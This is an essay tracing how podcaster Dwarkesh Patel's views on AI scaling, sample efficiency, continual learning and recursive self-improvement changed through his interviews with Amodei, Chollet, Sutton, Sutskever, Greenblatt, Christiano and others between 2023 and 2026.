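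In August 2023, four months before *Will scaling work?*, Patel asked Amodei in the interview *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)* how he would explain it if scaling stopped working short of human-level intelligence. Amodei said the labs could run out of data or computation, though he wouldn't bet on either. If neither was the cause and no other architecture helped, he would suspect that the problem was training models to predict the next word, because the tokens that matter most in a difficult program are rare and training might concentrate on the common ones instead.

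A few minutes later Patel asked why Amodei didn't expect data to be the constraint. Amodei said there were many sources of data and many ways to generate more, but that he shouldn't go into detail. Patel guessed he meant images and video. "There's just many different ways to do it," Amodei replied. In the December essay, the Skeptic opens with the data shortage, and the Believer can say only that researchers are confident about synthetic data. Patel couldn't check Amodei's answer, so the essay left the matter open.

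Patel also asked Amodei whether it was worrying that models needed to train on the whole internet and were still less capable than people. He compared an estimate of 10²⁵ FLOP for GPT-4 with 10¹⁴ for a person's first 20 years, but 10¹⁴ is normally an estimate of the brain's computation per second. Over 20 years that comes to about 6 × 10²² FLOP, so GPT-4 used roughly 160 times as much, not 100 billion times. Amodei called the difference in data a mystery. He estimated that models were two to three orders of magnitude smaller than the brain but trained on three to four orders of magnitude more data. He didn't think this would matter if scaling continued. Patel evidently thought it would, since his June 2026 essay was about sample efficiency.

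In his best-known question from that interview, he said models had memorised most of human knowledge and asked why they hadn't made a single new connection that led to a discovery. He argued that even a moderately intelligent person who knew that much would notice, for example, that two things caused the same symptom and see a possible cure.

Amodei agreed that the models had made no big discoveries. He thought they weren't skilled enough yet and expected scaling to improve them. But he conceded that knowing so much should already have given them an advantage, and said "I don't really have an answer to that." He thought biology was promising because discoveries there depend on knowing many facts, whereas a physicist has to think up a formula.

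Patel raised the puzzle again with Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken in 2025, using the example of magnesium and migraines. In his November 2026 essay, Patel recalls asking Amodei about it "two years ago" (it was three) and says that models now make such connections in mathematics on a large scale. He had pressed guests on models' failure to make these connections, and he now uses their success as evidence for his new forecast. The breakthroughs he cites answer his question only in part, because they came in mathematics, where a computer can check the answer, and not in medicine, where he had first looked for them.

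In another 2023 exchange, Patel told Amodei that he would have called Claude 2 AGI if someone had described it to him in 2018, and he asked why it plainly wasn't. Amodei said that he had been surprised too, that intelligence had turned out not to be a single scale, and that models were surpassing people at different times on different tasks. Patel used the same thought experiment in December 2025, this time with Gemini 3 and the year 2020, to defend changing his definition of AGI.

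### Defending scaling against François Chollet

Patel's interview with Francois Chollet came out in June 2024, on the day Chollet and Zapier co-founder Mike Knoop launched a million-dollar prize for solving ARC. Each ARC puzzle shows a few pairs of small grids that follow a hidden rule, and the solver has to apply the rule to a new grid. Every puzzle is different, so memorised solutions don't help.

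Patel told Chollet he was playing devil's advocate for scaling, and asked why unfamiliar problems would matter to a model that had seen everything in training. Chollet answered that nobody can train a model on everything, because the world changes every day. Patel then suggested that people might be less efficient learners than they seem, since schoolchildren go through years of algebra drills. Chollet accepted that reasoning needs building blocks, but said that learning more procedures makes a system more skilful without making it more intelligent. He defines intelligence as the ability to master any new problem quickly from very little data.

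Patel's best evidence was Jack Cole's model, which had scored 35 per cent on ARC with only 240 million parameters. He asked whether this put models on the same range as people, with the top of that range not far off. Chollet pointed out that Cole had trained the model on millions of similar puzzles and also fine-tuned it on each test puzzle. Without the fine-tuning, such models scored 1 or 2 per cent. He said most language models are frozen and learn nothing while people use them.

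"Devil's advocate" only partly described Patel's role in his interview with Chollet. Six months earlier, he had put the odds at 70 to 30 in favour of scaling, so he was arguing for the side he leaned towards. But he also told Chollet that he found the believers' explanations for the poor ARC scores "somewhat contrived", and he put those explanations to the critic best placed to rebut them.

A year later Patel was making similar complaints, that models don't change after release and that labs can't teach them every skill in advance. By June 2026 he had rejected his own earlier point about algebra drills, because models need so many more attempts at each exercise. Chollet may have helped to persuade him, but in June 2025 Patel gave more weight to the hundred hours he had spent on tools that disappointed him. He was also complaining about how models do over months at one job, rather than on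 unfamiliar puzzles.

### From a guest's forecast to a bet

In 2023, Patel asked Amodei what salary Claude would earn as an Anthropic employee. Amodei compared it to an intern in most areas and said that chatbots had no long life of prior experience to draw on. Patel moved on to the intelligence explosion without asking about this lack of experience.

By 2025, continual learning was a main subject of Patel's interviews. *How Does Claude 4 Think?*, the Dwarkesh Podcast interview with Douglas and Bricken, includes a chapter of about 15 minutes on whether it is a key bottleneck. Patel asked why his AI tools didn't improve the way his staff did, and Douglas answered that models would soon learn on the job.

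Patel answered both men by name in his June 2025 essay. They had used a tax return to illustrate what agents would soon do, and he used the same task in his forecast for 2028. He therefore got a more exact test from the interview than the one he had used in 2023. Douglas later supplied the example of the transformer in Patel's November 2026 essay.

### Sutton, Sutskever and Amodei on missing learning

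Later in 2025 Patel interviewed Richard Sutton, who thinks language models lack the core of learning. Patel had called the same weakness a huge problem that June, but with Sutton he defended the models. He asked whether imitating human text might give a model a good starting point for learning from experience. Sutton disagreed, arguing that imitation gives a model nothing to build on because a system that predicts text has no goal in the world and no way to find out whether it was right.

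In a follow-up episode, Patel said he understood Sutton's position much better than he had during the interview. He still thought imitation was useful and described it as reinforcement learning in which each attempt lasts one token. He compared it to fossil fuels, which will run out but whose use didn't lead civilisation to a dead end. He expected language models to reach AGI first and then build successors "almost certainly" based on Sutton's vision.

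That November, Patel raised the objection with Ilya Sutskever, asking why models need so much more data than people and why they are so much harder to teach. A senior researcher can train a junior one by talking and showing code, without designing a graded exercise for each step. Sutskever thought evolution might explain why people learn to see and move so easily. But he thought it could hardly explain how they learn programming or mathematics, which are too recent, so people probably just have a better way of learning. The episode's subtitle quotes him as saying that models "generalize dramatically worse than people".

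Patel published his December essay a week after the Sutskever interview. The two share a line of thought, and the title of the narrated essay, *What are we scaling?* (2025), is also a chapter title in the interview. Because the essay came out so soon afterwards, Patel may have written most of it before the interview, so Sutskever could have confirmed Patel's view more than he formed it.

When Amodei returned as a guest in February 2026, in *Dario Amodei*, Patel presented his objection to training skills in advance as a paraphrase of Sutton, though he added that he didn't know whether Sutton would put it that way. His examples, including Excel and the web browser, came from his own December essay, so he was asking Amodei to answer Patel's argument under Sutton's name.

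Amodei also conceded that there was "a genuine puzzle" about how much data models need. He suggested that people start with much that they inherit from evolution, while a model starts with random weights, so pretraining falls between evolution and a human education. Learning within the context window would fall between long-term and short-term human learning.

Patel challenged this. If wasteful training was acceptable because it resembled evolution, and the resulting model learned efficiently within its context window, he asked, why did companies need environments to teach it to use Slack? By June 2026 he had rejected the comparison with evolution.

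### When will it edit the podcast?

In 2023 Amodei predicted that within two or three years a model might pass for a generally well-educated person in an hour's conversation. Patel told him in 2026 that the prediction had been right. But Patel was unsatisfied, because he had assumed such a model could automate large parts of white-collar work. He therefore asked more specifically when a model would match the skill his video editors have after six months on the job.

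Amodei said that a sufficiently capable model would do it by using a computer as a person does. It could watch earlier interviews, read the reactions on Twitter, study the history of edits and ask the staff questions. Patel objected that computer use wasn't what stopped him. Models already did "maybe" a seven-out-of-ten job at choosing clips, he said, but he had no way to help them get better. (He had rated their work on his production tasks at five out of ten in June 2025.)

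Amodei then said that people who used coding agents rarely complained that the model hadn't worked at the company for a year, and that some Anthropic engineers no longer wrote any code. Patel replied that programming was unusual because the codebase serves as an external memory. Amodei said this would mean a model can learn by reading everything that a new employee learns in six months. Patel answered, "I honestly don't know how to think about this," and turned to a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but were about 20 per cent less productive.

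Reading can replace months of experience where people have written down what they know, but Patel's doubt was about jobs where they haven't. Amodei thought that broad training and long contexts might be enough even there. He also thought Anthropic had a good chance of solving continual learning within a year or two. When Patel pressed him for a date for the editor, he gave even odds that it would arrive in one to three years.

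Patel's question about when AI could replace his editor has since become a joke among listeners, who imagine the editor having to cut each new discussion of it. In his August 2026 interview with Ryan Greenblatt, Patel said he keeps asking it because abstractions are misleading when people discuss jobs they don't understand. That is a good reason, but it also makes many guests' forecasts depend on how well models handle video. Greenblatt said the date for an AI editor depended heavily on how hard the labs worked on video.

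### Self-improvement, from objection to belief

Patel had also put a sceptical question about self-improvement to Amodei in February. He asked why, if a better model helps a lab build the next one, the labs kept trading places instead of the one with the best coding model pulling ahead. Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up the work by 15 to 20 per cent, up from perhaps 5 per cent six months earlier. He said the effect had been too small to notice and was only now starting to matter.

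Patel told Greenblatt he had long been sceptical that human-level AI would lead quickly to superintelligence. At the time, he expected shortages of computation and expert data to slow progress. He asked why, if intelligence speeds up research so much, the many researchers trying to get models to reason in 2022 hadn't succeeded sooner. Greenblatt said they could have gone faster if they had been able to run each experiment immediately and without bugs, and that extra computation had helped to hide their mistakes.

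Patel also doubted that models would come up with something like scaling laws, whose benefits take longer to check than a fall in a small model's loss. Greenblatt thought machine learning was much shallower than mathematics and that its big ideas were easy to state ("we can explain scaling laws really quickly"). He expected models to fall short on practical judgement about experiments rather than on deep insight.

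Patel returned to several parts of this conversation in November. He called progress in mathematics "a huge intuition pump", and it became the starting point of his essay. He imagined training a model to build a player that improves as it repeats a video game, and in his replies to readers he proposed measuring progress by the speed of learning a new game. He also asked whether AI research, like mathematics, had discoveries that someone could make by connecting distant specialities. Greenblatt expected fewer such discoveries in machine learning, but Patel kept the idea and supported it with Douglas's account of the transformer.

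He wrote that Greenblatt had made a "pretty good case" that such a speed-up was plausible. This fits the November essay, where he says his views had changed over the previous three months.

On 11 September he asked three researchers for the best argument on the other side. Suppose it is 2036, no war or ban has intervened, and superintelligences haven't transformed the world. What was the most likely technical reason? Patel's guests gave different answers:

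- Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, thought models might master everything that people put into a benchmark but fail to carry it over to real work, with continual learning still unsolved. He considered this unlikely.
- John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI and now chief scientist at Thinking Machines, described a cycle in which each new model amazes people until "it starts to feel dumb after a month or so". Nobody knows how many more times this will happen, and the remaining weaknesses hold research back each time.
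- Charlie O'Neill, who leads model training at Baseten, said it depended on how far the present recipe of transformers and reinforcement learning is from the best learner that could run on a chip.

In December 2025, Patel had described much the same cycle as Schulman, and his November forecast can only be right if that cycle ends soon. O'Neill's answer raises a separate risk, that a million automated researchers could keep improving the current recipe even if it is the wrong one.

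Patel's *Noam Brown* (2026), released six days later, is an interview with an OpenAI researcher who had helped to create o1. OpenAI had just announced its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, for which 10,000 agents had generated 130 billion tokens in 88 hours. Patel calculated that one person thinking eight hours a day would need 4,000 years to produce as much. He asked why dividing the work among so many agents hadn't reduced efficiency more. Brown said that it does reduce efficiency somewhat, because no single agent has the whole context, and that the science on teams of that size wasn't yet very good.

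The comparison shows how much thinking a lab can now buy in a few days, but 10,000 agents working in parallel for 88 hours isn't the same as one person thinking for 4,000 years. Each agent produced only about 13 million tokens. The next 18 minutes of the interview were about what progress in mathematics implied for self-improvement, the question the essay answered two months later.

Patel's interview *Paul Christiano* (2026) came out three days after the essay. Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and had recently joined OpenAI's board, put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if nobody slowed down. Patel's own date, 2030, looked cautious by comparison. When Patel asked how likely an AI takeover was over the same year, Christiano said it looked more like 10 per cent than 1 per cent.

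He nevertheless asked the kind of question his critics were asking, such as how a system trained in a data centre could become competent in the real world, the gap that Millidge had described in September. Christiano thought that even a system trained entirely in a data centre could leave people with very little chance of competing. Patel also asked why revenue growth was slowing if METR was right that progress had doubled. In December 2025 he had used low revenue as evidence against other people's short timelines, and he was now applying the same test to his own.

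### How much the guests changed his mind

Patel gives the interviews some credit, saying that he debated the question "both on and off the podcast". The unrecorded conversations may have mattered more. He thanks Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, for working with him on much of the November essay. Larsen's group had been forecasting automated AI research long before Patel accepted the idea.

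Patel introduced Schulman, Millidge and O'Neill as friends from whom he learns a lot, and chose them partly because their companies let them speak fairly openly. O'Neill had already answered Patel's sample-efficiency essay in a post, *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, which also argued that the gap measured "the wrong loop". Some guests volunteer, such as Gwern, who recalls that he had met Patel at a private conference and wanted to get his part of the scaling story on the record. When an answer from one of these guests matches a later essay by Patel, he and the guest may have agreed before the recording began.

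Self-improvement was also a common subject that autumn. On 19 September, Lambert (2026) wrote in *Where I stand on RSI* that the competitive culture of San Francisco's AI scene amplifies any concern about AI. A week later, Naam (2026) set out a sceptic's case in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*. Mowshowitz records that many people, including Christiano and the AI Futures Project, revised their timelines after METR's November report. Patel dates his change of mind to the summer, so the report can't have started it, but the mathematical results could have changed his and his guests' views at the same time without any of them persuading the others.

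In October the trading firm Jane Street, one of the podcast's sponsors, planned to hold its own debate on the intelligence explosion, with Greenblatt, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil on the panel. All three appeared on Patel's podcast that year. Patel expected the November episode with Kokotajlo and Erdil to be a debate too, but found that they agreed on much more than he had thought.
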